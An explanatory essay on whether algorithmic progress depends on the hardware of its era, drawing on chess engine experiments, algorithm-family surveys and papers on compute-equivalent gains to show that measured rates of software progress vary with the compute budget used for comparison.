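# Do algorithms adapt to the hardware of their era? Evidence from chess, solvers and neural networks, and what it means for measuring progress

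## The question and the test that could answer it

Computers now solve problems that were out of reach thirty years ago, partly because machines carry out more operations per second and partly because people have found methods that need fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time, due to better methods, in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, such as a given strength at chess, a proved optimum for a factory schedule or a given accuracy in labelling photographs. Researchers measure this computation, or compute, in arithmetic operations, chess positions searched or processor time. They usually state progress as a rate, such as the percentage fall per year or the number of months it takes for the compute needed to halve.

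Anyone who quotes such a rate assumes that progress in methods can be measured separately from progress in machines. That assumption may not hold, because people write programs for the computers they have, pick settings by trying them on those computers, and drop ideas that run badly there. This fitting of algorithms to the hardware of their time, by design, tuning or selection, is co-adaptation. If it is strong, a method from 2020 might beat one from 1995 a hundredfold on a recent machine but only slightly on a 1995 machine, and the measured rate of progress would depend on which machine was used for the comparison.

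### Two matches

In the July 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an experiment to test this doubt. Chess engines, the programs that choose moves by searching through possible continuations, have an unusually long history and one consistent measure of strength. Christiano attributes their progress to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He thinks public information is enough to separate the effects of better software and bigger computers, but not to measure how much the adaptation contributed. He wanted to forecast what a very large increase in software research would achieve, and for that it helps to know how much past progress did not depend on computers getting bigger.

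Christiano proposes taking two engines from very different years, each close to the best of its day, and playing two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. If the new engine needed only 1% of the old hardware and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware, to use Christiano's made-up figures, the gain would be 100-fold in the first match and 10,000-fold in the second. The first match measures improvement on the task the old engine's programmers were optimising for, while the second also includes adaptation to modern hardware. Christiano expects the usual estimates of software progress to fall between the two results and to vary with the hardware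 used for the evaluation.

For the old-budget match, Christiano asks for whatever modern program works best on a tiny computer, which need not be the modern champion, and ideally one that a dedicated team still maintains for that purpose. If people have stopped working on such programs, the match understates what software research could have done. Opening books and endgame tables, which store knowledge computed in advance, should stay out if producing them took more compute than the old engine's programmers could have afforded, because they would give the new engine the benefit of modern hardware. In the new-budget match, giving the old engine enough compute may be too expensive, and Christiano was willing to settle for rough bounds there.

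One reader objected that chess is a biased choice. The reader argued that a game has a long, smooth record only if nobody had a sudden breakthrough, and that progress on other problems ranges from almost purely hardware-driven to almost purely software-driven. Christiano replied that one learns about a new domain by looking at a number of old ones, and that factoring and logic problems would be worth studying in the same way. The objection seems right about chess alone, and it is a reason to want the same test in fields with different histories.

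### A gain that varies with compute

To compare the two matches, we can use the compute-equivalent gain, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function of compute. If an old method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method A′ reaches the same level with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at C. A value of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the compute. Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a single multiplier, the special case in which f is constant. The gain can also be undefined, because if one method stops improving at a level that the other passes, no finite amount of compute will let it catch up.

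An invented example shows what happens when f is not constant. Let C₀ be a small budget at which both methods have the same error. Above it, the error of the old method falls as (C/C₀)^(−0.8b) and that of the new method as (C/C₀)^(−b), where b is some positive number. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs a budget C′ for which

(C′/C₀)^(−b) = (C/C₀)^(−0.8b), so C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^0.8 and f(C) = C/C′ = (C/C₀)^0.2.

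The two matches use the same pair of algorithms and differ only in compute budget. In the first, the old method gets 10⁵ C₀, a typical budget of its day, and the new method reaches the same error with 10⁴ C₀, ten times less. In the second, the new method gets 10⁸ C₀, a typical budget of its own day, and the old method needs 10^(8/0.8) = 10¹⁰ C₀ to reach the same error, a hundred times more. If twenty years separate the two methods, the first match gives efficiency growth of about 12% a year, which halves the required compute every six years. The second gives about 26% a year, which halves it every three.

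*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, models the capability of AI systems as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Progress is scale-dependent if it changes the line's slope, because it then saves a larger factor of compute at some budgets than at others. Progress that shifts the whole line without changing its slope saves the same factor at every budget. The paper's main estimate explicitly assumes a shift, and changes in slope are left for later work.

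If f varies, the answer also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline for measuring the gain. Gundlach and colleagues show this with one series of language models whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year against one reference and not at all against another.

The two rates in the example are valid answers to different questions. The old-budget rate is the relevant one for hardware overhang, a situation in which existing hardware would already support much higher performance if better algorithms were available. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for the case in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software.

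### Four combinations

Christiano's matches are designed to find how much compute makes the engines equal. A cross-era test can give the same information by running old and new software on both old and new hardware and recording how well each combination does. Hippke, who had already measured modern chess engines at reduced compute, suggested such a test in the discussion under Christiano's post. It would run a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine, each on a 1997 PC and a 2021 PC. With b set to 0.5 and an error of 100% at C₀, the invented example gives these four results.

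| | Old budget (10⁵ C₀) | New budget (10⁸ C₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1% error | 0.063% error |
| New method | 0.32% error | 0.01% error |

The error falls by a factor of 100 from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the method cuts it by a factor of 3.2, and changing only the budget cuts it by a factor of 16. Those two multiply to about 50. The remaining factor of 2, which is Christiano's third factor, appears only when the new method is used with the new budget.

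If one cell is missing, the joint factor of 2 is wrongly credited to hardware or software alone. Without the old method at the new budget, one sees a fall from 1% to 0.32% from the software and then to 0.01% from the hardware, so bigger computers get credit for a factor of 32 when they would have delivered 16 alone. Without the new method at the old budget, the software gets credit for 6.3 instead of 3.2. Hippke's earlier work had left out the old engine on new hardware, and Christiano listed that measurement first among the things that would have earned a larger prize. A race between just the two mixed cells, like the one that gives *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) its name, shows whether software or hardware gained more over the period but cannot isolate the joint factor.

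Even with all four cells, the size of that factor depends on the scale of the scores. This is a problem in chess, where strength is usually measured in Elo, a scale that predicts the score between two players from the difference in their ratings. Hippke reported in the same discussion that a doubling of compute adds about 300 points at very small budgets but only about 30 after ten doublings. An engine exactly twice as efficient as its predecessor at every budget would therefore gain about 300 points on the slow machine and about 30 on the fast one. Its f is constant, so it has not adapted to either machine, but the four ratings taken at face value would suggest that it had adapted to *small* computers. It is safer to convert the ratings back into compute, as in Christiano's two matches, and compare the factors.

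### Methods that scale better

If a careful test does find a larger gain at the new budget, one possible reason is the mathematics of the methods. Computer scientists describe an algorithm's running time by how it grows with the size n of the problem. For example, O(n²) means that, ignoring constant factors, the number of steps grows no faster than n² once n is large. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly is faster on large enough problems, but its overhead may make it slower on small ones.

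Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n × log₂n. The new one is slower until n reaches about 13,700, the crossover point. On a computer that can run 10⁸ steps in the time available, the old algorithm can solve problems up to size 10,000, and the new one only up to about 7,700. On a computer that can run 10¹² steps, the old algorithm reaches one million and the new one about 40 million. The better algorithm depends on the machine, even though nobody tuned either one to particular hardware.

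Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the broadest evidence on how much this matters. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. For each family, they calculated how far the number of steps at a chosen problem size had fallen since the first algorithm. Algorithms that search a data set for a point's nearest neighbour improved about 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million. The median rate of improvement across families was 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Only 18% of families improved faster than hardware at size one thousand, compared with 43% at one billion.

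So the same historical record gives a median rate of improvement nearly five times as high for large problems. Problem size is not compute, but people with bigger computers take on bigger problems. A survey that uses the problem sizes of its day will therefore find that algorithms have been improving at exactly the sizes that better hardware has led people to tackle.

These rates come from formulas, not measured running times, and leaving out constant factors could make the newer algorithms look better than they are. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and got nearly the same improvements. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) relies on that finding to extend the analysis to methods that accept a small error. Sherry and Thompson made the check for problems of size one million,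 so it is less reassuring for small problems, where overhead matters most. They also concede that the distortion may be worse in the families they could not check. Their example is Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 method for multiplying matrices. To their knowledge, no one has implemented it or any of its successors, because the constants are so large. Just under half of all families show little or no improvement at any size, so improvement that depends on problem size is common but not universal.

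The crossover point, the input size at which a new algorithm starts to beat older ones, can be too large for any conceivable computer. In October 2026 two papers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, refuted a long-standing conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part logical conditions, or clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates when the Anthropic algorithm, which counts the solutions, would start to beat the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover point is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, a number with 127 digits, even after improvements that lowered it from 2³³⁸⁵⁸. Measured as a compute-equivalent gain on any real machine, this advance would appear as a large loss.

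### Tuning and selection at the budgets of the day

A gap between the two matches can also arise from what people chose to work on. Most programs have dozens of adjustable settings, and programmers choose these settings, as well as whole methods, by experimenting on current machines. In the blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson offered two versions of this idea to explain why hardware and algorithms seemed to have improved at similar speeds. Perhaps there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and faster computers let people try more of them. Or perhaps people already knew of better algorithms whose overhead was too large for smaller hardware, and have slowly been switching to them.

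If faster computers only speed up the search for ideas, those ideas may work well on old machines, and the old-budget match will show the full gain. The match will show less than the full gain only if faster computers also lead to a switch to methods with a bigger overhead.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the argument about selection to AI. They contrast two simple models of how capability depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and the training compute, T. In the conventional model, capability is A × T, so a better algorithm raises capability by the same proportion at any scale. In the extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, where min is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until compute increases. Past progress in AI looks biased towards large scale. This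 may reflect which algorithms exist, but it may equally have arisen because compute was growing. Researchers short of compute would have had no incentive to look for algorithms that help only at a scale they could not reach, and no way to test them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting limit on compute, research might turn towards making better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

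Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this selection works in practice. A new method has to beat a baseline that others have spent years tuning. If its advantage at today's budgets is slight, a clumsy first implementation will lose, and the idea will look like a failure. Even a bad implementation would win at a budget where the advantage is a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues add that there could be algorithms that do worse than existing ones at small scale but would do better if scaled up.

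A cross-era test cannot distinguish selection from mathematics, because both produce the same rising f(C). At the old budget, it measures the best method anyone has developed for that budget, which may be well short of the best method possible. This is why Christiano wanted a modern engine with a team still working on tiny computers. A small gain at low compute would show that thirty years of research aimed at new machines did little for old ones, but not that old machines could not have benefited from thirty years of research.

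### Fit to the kind of machine

So far, this section has described computers only by their speed. They also differ in memory size, how quickly data moves between memory and processor, how many processing units work in parallel, and which instructions they support. A program can therefore suit one kind of machine but not another with the same nominal speed.

Memory traffic is probably the most important case. Arithmetic speed limits a program only if it performs many operations on each piece of data it fetches. Otherwise the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data, and making them faster does not help. The program's attainable speed is roughly either the peak rate of arithmetic, or the bytes memory delivers per second times the operations performed per byte, whichever is smaller.

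Two hypothetical programs that solve the same problem show how new hardware can change which one is faster. An older computer performs up to 10 billion operations a second, and its memory delivers 10 billion bytes a second. Program P needs 100 billion operations and performs one for every four bytes it fetches, so memory limits it to 2.5 billion operations a second and it takes 40 seconds. Program Q needs 500 billion operations but performs four for every byte, so it runs at the full 10 billion a second and takes 50 seconds. The next computer can perform four times as many operations a second but has the same memory. P still takes 40 seconds because memory limits it, while Q now takes 12.5. Q has gone from slightly slower than P to about three times as fast, even though it still performs five times as many operations.

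Hardware has moved in this direction. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, estimate that the access speed of main memory has improved by only 3% a year since 2000, while its capacity has grown by 24% a year. They studied 118 families of algorithms, largely those of Sherry and Thompson, and found that in 17% of them no single algorithm is best in both running time and memory. In those families the right choice depends on the machine, and the share of such families has risen over the decades. Capacity can matter even more than speed because it limits the size of problem an algorithm can handle. An algorithm whose memory use grows as n² fills 32 gigabytes at a problem size of about 64,000. With a hundredth of the memory, its limit is about 6,400, however long it runs.

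Counts of abstract steps don't capture any of this. Sherry and Thompson deliberately left out improvements that only spread the same work over several processors or only save memory, so their figures measure better scaling and exclude hardware-specific tuning. The prediction in Hanson's post bears on what they left out. Hanson expected parallel algorithms to keep improving at the old pace while serial ones fell behind, because gains in single-processor speed had slowed and gains in parallel hardware had not.

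The easiest way to imitate an old computer is to give a new one less time, but this reproduces only the old computing budget and keeps the new memory, caches and instructions. In the exchange with Hippke, Christiano asked for a design that separates these effects. It would first measure how many positions per second each of the two engines searches on each of the two machines. It would then measure each engine's strength as a function of positions searched per move, once with the old machine's memory and once with the new machine's. The four speeds would show how well each program fits each processor. The four curves would show how well each program uses the positions it searches, and whether it needs a modern amount of memory to do so.

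## Chess engines across computer generations

As it searches, a chess engine estimates which side stands better in the positions it reaches. The work grows quickly as the engine looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves each turn, where looking four turns ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means a million. Engines save work by pruning (ignoring moves that look unlikely to matter) and by keeping a hash table, an in-memory store of positions they have already analysed. Programmers call each position searched a node and measure an engine's speed in nodes per second.

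Nodes per second is a good way to compare two machines running the same engine but a bad way to compare two engines, because one engine may spend longer on each position and need to search fewer of them. The forum post *Some fun with Komodo 8* reports a 100-game match between Komodo 8 (2014) and Shredder 6 (2002), with both looking ten turns ahead. They came out about equal, although Shredder searched 2.3 million positions on average and Komodo only 64,000.

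### Slowing down a modern engine

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the leading free engine, and slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. The slowed copies could search fewer positions, as they would on an older processor. Hippke then converted these search budgets into millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and matched them to the processors of each year. At about 68 MIPS the engine's rating fell to 2,850, roughly the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. A 100 MHz Intel 486, released in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. On this estimate, a desktop PC with the right software could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did so with 480 special-purpose chess chips.

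Hippke estimated the error at perhaps 20% for compute and up to two years for the dates. Hippke also kept memory the same throughout, conceding that this may be unrealistic for very old machines.

A year later, after Christiano had asked for raw data, Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Hippke started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3,302 on CCRL, a list for which volunteers play engines against each other under fixed conditions. Under those conditions, the engine could search about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played this version against a copy with half the time, then that copy against one with a quarter, and so on through twelve halvings.

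For comparison, Hippke added results for another engine, Houdini 3, from Laskos's experiment in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. In Hippke's copy of these results, the gain from a doubling falls from 303 points at the smallest budget to 79 at four million positions per move. Laskos's full series has two more doublings. The table lines up the two engines by the larger budget in each match, which differs by at most 7% between the engines.

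| Positions per move | Elo from the last doubling, Stockfish 8 | Elo from the last doubling, Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 14 | 68 |
| 8.5 million | 20 | 78 |
| 4.2 million | 28 | 79 |
| 2.1 million | 35 | 93 |
| 1.1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 530,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 260,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 130,000 | 175 | 156 |
| 66,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 33,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 17,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 8,200 | 335 | 280 |
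| 4,000 | not tested | 303 |

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 300 predicts 85%. Doubling the compute is therefore decisive when the engines have little of it and barely noticeable when they have a lot, at least for Stockfish. Some of this difference comes from chess itself, because two very strong players draw most of their games even if one of them calculates twice as much. In Laskos's match with the least compute, 16% of the games were draws, and in the match with the most, 67% were.

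Doubling the search budget also gains less when the budget is extremely small. Blass, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, cites matches in which Stockfish gained only 40 Elo points when it went from 100 to 200 positions, but 286 when it went from 3,125 to 6,250. At the other extreme, Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, remarks that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost none for top engines. That overstates the decline for fast games. In *Useful data*, a page of measurements that the Stockfish developers maintain, 20% more time still added about 25 points for Stockfish 15 in games of five seconds a side, compared with 33 to 38 for Stockfish 7. The gain per doubling depends on both the engine and the budget, so 70 points is not a constant.

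Over the twelve steps that both series cover, Stockfish 8 lost 1,399 points and Houdini 3 lost 1,763. One reader asked whether Stockfish was better optimised for limited hardware. Hippke replied that developers want to win competitions, where engines search many millions of positions per move, but test their changes in games of about half a minute, where engines search a few million. Hippke thought nobody optimises for searches smaller than that, so performance there is left to chance, though a Stockfish developer would know better. The Stockfish series is noisy, with successive losses of 108, 67, 53 and 175 points, so the difference in totals is more reliable than any single step.

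### How old a computer would have been enough?

In the repeat experiment, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, compared with 1994 hardware in the first version. PC engines of the time reached that level around 2006, so Stockfish 8's lead shrank from about 15 years to about ten. Hippke called the new result "quantitatively different" from the first but "qualitatively similar", and thought it more reliable because it used measured speeds on old processors instead of MIPS.

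The number of positions looks sound. Interpolating in Hippke's series gives about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2,850. Meloni ran more than 110,000 games for *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* and found that Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit 2.2.1. That older engine is rated 2,830 on a Swedish list whose scale is based on games against humans.

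The date is much less certain because it depends on how much time the engine has per move. At the usual tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, an engine has three minutes per move, so it can search 83,000 positions at fewer than 500 per second. In the benchmarks Hippke collected, a 386 processor from 1989 already reached 1,000 per second. At one second per move, the engine would need to search 83,000 per second, a speed between those of a Pentium from 1995 (6,200) and a Pentium III from 1999 (127,000). The 1997 date therefore fits a pace of about one second per move, not a tournament game.

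Other uncertainties are smaller. Hippke warned that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. Stockfish 8 also had to be recompiled for older instruction sets, and Hippke guessed that a version written for such a machine might run a few times faster, which would move the date back further. The experiment gives a rough estimate of the compute that modern software saves, but not a precise number of years.

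### Speeding up an old engine

Christiano had also asked for the opposite test, running an old engine on a modern machine, and Hippke tried it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Fritz was the obvious candidate, but versions from before 2001 can't communicate with today's testing software, so Hippke chose Rebel 6.0, from a series that won a world computer championship in 1992. Hippke ran it against Stockfish overnight.

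Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel, which doesn't show how large the gap is, because an engine that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000. Rebel is rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish 13 on modern hardware. With a gap that large, Hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games. Running Rebel on a modern machine must narrow the gap, but to measure by how much, Hippke would have needed about 15 days of computing to collect even ten draws, and he was on holiday without a good computer.

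A smaller version of the test did work. Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster, going from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points.

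Hippke divided those 189 points by the total gap between the two versions to estimate compute's share of progress, which depends heavily on the choice of rating scale. On CCRL, where engines play many different opponents, the gap is 379 points, and compute appears to explain 50% of progress. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other, the gap is 631 points, and compute's share appears to be only 30%. Hippke concluded that compute accounts for 30–50% of progress and algorithms for the rest.

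The larger gap, 631 points, is hard to reconcile with the matches. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points from each of the first three doublings. To close a gap of 379 points, it would have to gain 95 from each of the remaining two, and to close the gap of 631 it would have to gain 221 from each, although the gain from each doubling normally falls. Matches between related engines seem to exaggerate the difference between them, as Hippke also thought.

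The division also leaves the hardware gain out of the total. Both gaps compare the two versions at equal computing budgets, so they measure software alone. Adding the 189 points from hardware brings the total to 568 on the CCRL scale and 820 on the self-play scale, which makes compute's share 33% and 23%, respectively. Counting doublings is simpler than using ratings. Hardware contributed three and software five, so compute's share is three-eighths, or about 38%. Software efficiency grew by about 54% a year and hardware speed by about 30%.

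Before running any of these experiments, Hippke predicted in the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that about 70% of the gain would come from algorithms, give or take ten percentage points. Hippke reasoned that Stockfish had gained 700 points in eight years at constant compute, while compute had grown 400-fold, which would yield 375 points at 70 points per doubling.

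Those inputs are inconsistent. A 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which at 70 points each gives 605 points and lowers the algorithmic share to 54%. A gain of 375 points would need only a 41-fold increase. Hippke later measured an eightfold increase, which at the same rate gives 210 points and an algorithmic share of 77%. The prediction of 70% was close to the 67% that the CCRL figures imply, but mainly because overstated hardware growth lowered the predicted share while an arithmetic slip raised it.

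*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes an earlier, more informal match that also favoured software. Silver had heard two strong players, one a grandmaster, claim that engines had improved in the previous decade only because computers were faster. Silver ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a quad-core desktop about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. If the speeds are right, after eight years of software development Komodo needed less than a fiftieth of Deep Shredder's compute to match it.

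Six games is a small sample, though, and the factor of 50 is the speed difference for Komodo, not for Shredder. One reader questioned whether software from 2006 could make efficient use of a 2014 processor. Silver had avoided part of this problem by rejecting Shredder 8, from 2004, because it could use only one of the four cores.

### Gains that grow with the budget

The Stockfish comparison covers fast games on modern computers. Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to study play with much less compute, the amount used at the 1995 world computer championship, which Fritz won. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 as the modern engine to avoid the neural networks of later versions and the compute used to train them. A team with modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute. Modern hardware would have let a team win with the old software while spending less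 than a thousandth as much on compute, and probably far less.

Hardware has therefore contributed more than software to reaching the 1995 level of play. Christiano thinks software has contributed far more than hardware to reaching the 2015 level, because the old engines basically can't scale to modern strength. So the old-budget match gives a factor of about 50, while the new-budget match may not give a finite factor.

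A 50-fold saving over about 20 years is an improvement of 22% a year, less than half the 54% estimated from the two Stockfish versions. We would expect a gap in this direction if newer engines suit bigger compute budgets. But the two comparisons cover different engines and decades, and Stockfish 13 has a neural network, so we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptation.

The best evidence comes from one pair of engines compared at two time budgets. The Stockfish developers report in *Useful data* that in games with 10 seconds a side, plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17, which came out about three years later. In games with six times as long on the clock, it needs about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17. The compute-equivalent gain from the same three years of work thus rose from about 6 to about 16 as the budget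 grew sixfold. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the developers tested handicaps only up to a factor of eight, at which Stockfish 17 was still clearly ahead.

Data on the same page suggest a mechanism. Newer versions of Stockfish prune more, which lowers their branching factor, the number by which an engine's work multiplies when it looks one turn further ahead. Stockfish 10 needs about 7.5 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 10 turns. The ratio is still about 7 at depth 20, but it rises to 21 at depth 30, 53 at depth 35 and 338 at depth 49. Stockfish 17 therefore scales better with depth, which would help on any machine fast enough to search that deep. Depth is only a rough stand-in for strength, however, because an engine that prunes heavily may miss something.

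*Measuring hardware overhang* shows that Stockfish 8 has a smaller lead over engines of the time on 386-era machines than on later ones. Hippke's explanation is that no algorithm can do very much on very slow hardware.

### What a straight line through history measures

Thompson and colleagues estimate the role of hardware without running any engines. They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in strength, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power.

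The 88% is a correlation across history, so it need not contradict Hippke's results, which attribute at most half of the improvement to compute. Software and computers both improved almost every year, and because compute is the only explanatory variable, the 88% also includes the effect of software that improved alongside it, including software that came to suit bigger computers. The figure measures how well one could have predicted an engine's strength from its hardware, but not how strong the engines of 1957 or 1995 would be on the hardware of 2019.

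Thompson and colleagues argue that more compute caused the better results. They say that engineers in the fields they study routinely run experiments to check that more compute improves results, and that nobody would have spent so much on computers if it didn't. They make a partial exception for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers in use fell and developers had less reason to prove that extra compute was worth having.

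Every doubling in the table above made the engine stronger, so the experiments with single engines support part of this argument, but they don't support the straight line. Over the top four doublings, Stockfish 8 gained 97 points, or about 81 for a tenfold increase, which is a third of the historical slope. A likely explanation is that each engine's returns flatten and programmers then write a better engine, whose curve is still steep at the new budget. Over 60 years, the successive engines form a nearly straight line, though no single engine would have followed it.

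Historical ratings can also mix hardware gains with software gains. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated engines since 1984, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes a jump in the association's list in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. That year the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz quad-core machine with 2 GB, and at the same time a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other lists also jumped without changing hardware, so both the faster machine and the new engine seem to have contributed. Hippke used the Swedish list as the record of how strong PC engines were in each year.

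### Memory and processor cores

The slowed-down copies of Stockfish kept a modern amount of memory for their hash tables. Hippke thought the effect was only a few Elo points.

The measurements in *Useful data* support this for moderate table sizes but not for very small ones. In games of a minute a side, cutting Stockfish 15.1's table from 64 MB to 16 MB made no measurable difference, but cutting it to 4 MB weakened the engine by 22 points, and to 1 MB by 48. Memory matters more in longer games because the engine has more positions to store. With four minutes a side, the engine was 21 points weaker with 16 MB than with 256 MB, and 95 points weaker with 1 MB. The limited memory of a late-1990s PC might therefore have weakened Stockfish by a few tens of points in a tournament game, which is not negligible but is much less than the hundreds of points that separate the engines.

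The number of processor cores makes a bigger difference. To use several cores, an engine has to divide its search among them without duplicating too much work. Hippke notes in the discussion under Christiano's post that almost all engines before about 1996 either couldn't do this or did it badly. Stockfish does it well. In one-minute games, it scored 179 points higher with eight cores than with one. A single-core copy given eight times as much time scored 218 points higher, so the eight cores gave about 82% of the benefit of a processor eight times as fast.

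This is a simple kind of co-adaptation, because the work programmers put into dividing the search gives no benefit on a single-core PC from 1997. The benefit also depends on the compute budget. With 64 cores, Stockfish's efficiency is around 50% in fairly short games, and the developers extrapolate that it could exceed 80% on more than 300 cores at the long time limits of major engine tournaments.

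### A neural network for ordinary processors

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula handwritten by chess experts. In August of that year, its developers added NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which came from engines for shogi (Japanese chess). NNUE raised Stockfish's rating by about 90 points in their test games, although Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* notes that the gain "depends somewhat on the hardware".

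Neural networks usually run on graphics processors, which carry out thousands of similar operations at once. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains how NNUE's unusual shape suits it to an ordinary processor. Nearly all of its parameters, about 10.5 million, are in the first layer, and the three layers after it have only 17,500 in total. For any given position, most inputs to the first layer are zero, and a typical move changes only a few, so the engine can update its previous result instead of starting again. The remaining layers use 8-bit integers, which the processor can handle quickly with vector instructions that apply one operation to many numbers at a time.

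*Useful data* shows that when the developers switched off the updating trick in a 2023 version of Stockfish, speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions per second and the engine lost about 68 points. Without the trick, most of the original gain from the network would have disappeared.

Whether NNUE improves Stockfish depends on the search budget. Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compared Stockfish 13 with the network and with the old formula. Below about 700 or 800 positions per move, the old formula was as good as the network and sometimes better. At very large budgets, the network needed only a sixteenth as many positions to reach the same strength. Because the old formula is about twice as fast, the network's advantage in processor time is closer to eightfold at large budgets, and at tiny budgets the network does worse.

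On an old machine the loss could be larger. At two bytes per parameter, NNUE's first layer takes up about 21 MB. A well-equipped 1997 PC could hold that, so one commenter's view on Christiano's post that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 computer had seems exaggerated. But the network would have competed with the hash table for memory, and processors of the time had much weaker vector instructions or none. Another commenter suggested measuring how much strength NNUE loses without vector instructions, which would directly test for hardware-specific tuning.

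According to Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in the forum post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, the old formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, and the developers removed it in August 2023. That was an obvious choice for the amount of computation available on current hardware, but anyone who now tests the latest Stockfish with very little computation gets an engine without the component that may have worked best under those conditions.

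Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, uses a much larger network and normally runs on a graphics processor. In Meloni's tests, it played at a rating above 2,200 after looking at a single position, without searching the opponent's replies, and at about 3,000 with 100 positions per move. But it searches about a thousand times more slowly than Stockfish, so playing well with few positions doesn't necessarily make it suitable for slow computers. Even with a good graphics card, Meloni couldn't go beyond 100,000 positions per move.

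The order changes when the engines are compared by computing time. Hippke found that Leela would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament pace, and that Stockfish 8 would reach the same level with about half the compute. Changing the amount of compute affected Leela's rating somewhat more than Stockfish's. Each of Leela's evaluations takes a large, fixed amount of computation, so a slow processor without a graphics card can complete only a few. If the network is large enough, an old machine may not be able to run it at all. Hippke concluded that old hardware is less useful for neural networks, which would reduce any hardware overhang.

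### Knowledge computed in advance

Opening books list good first moves, and endgame tables store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Hippke thought books had a small effect, which had probably shrunk as engines improved. He estimated that tables for up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 rating points.

The Stockfish developers report in *Useful data* that tables of up to six pieces added 15 to 17 points for most versions before NNUE, about 7 for the first version with it, and under 3 for Stockfish 15. For Stockfish 17.1 the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The engine, and the network in particular, now seems to handle on its own most of what the tables once supplied.

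Producing the knowledge in the network also takes compute, which a match does not measure. According to the Stockfish 14 announcement, the engine's evaluation improved partly because of training on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. So an engine that runs well on an ordinary processor depends on the output of another that needs graphics processors. The developers also wrote a program that trains the network on graphics processors in a couple of hours once the data exist.

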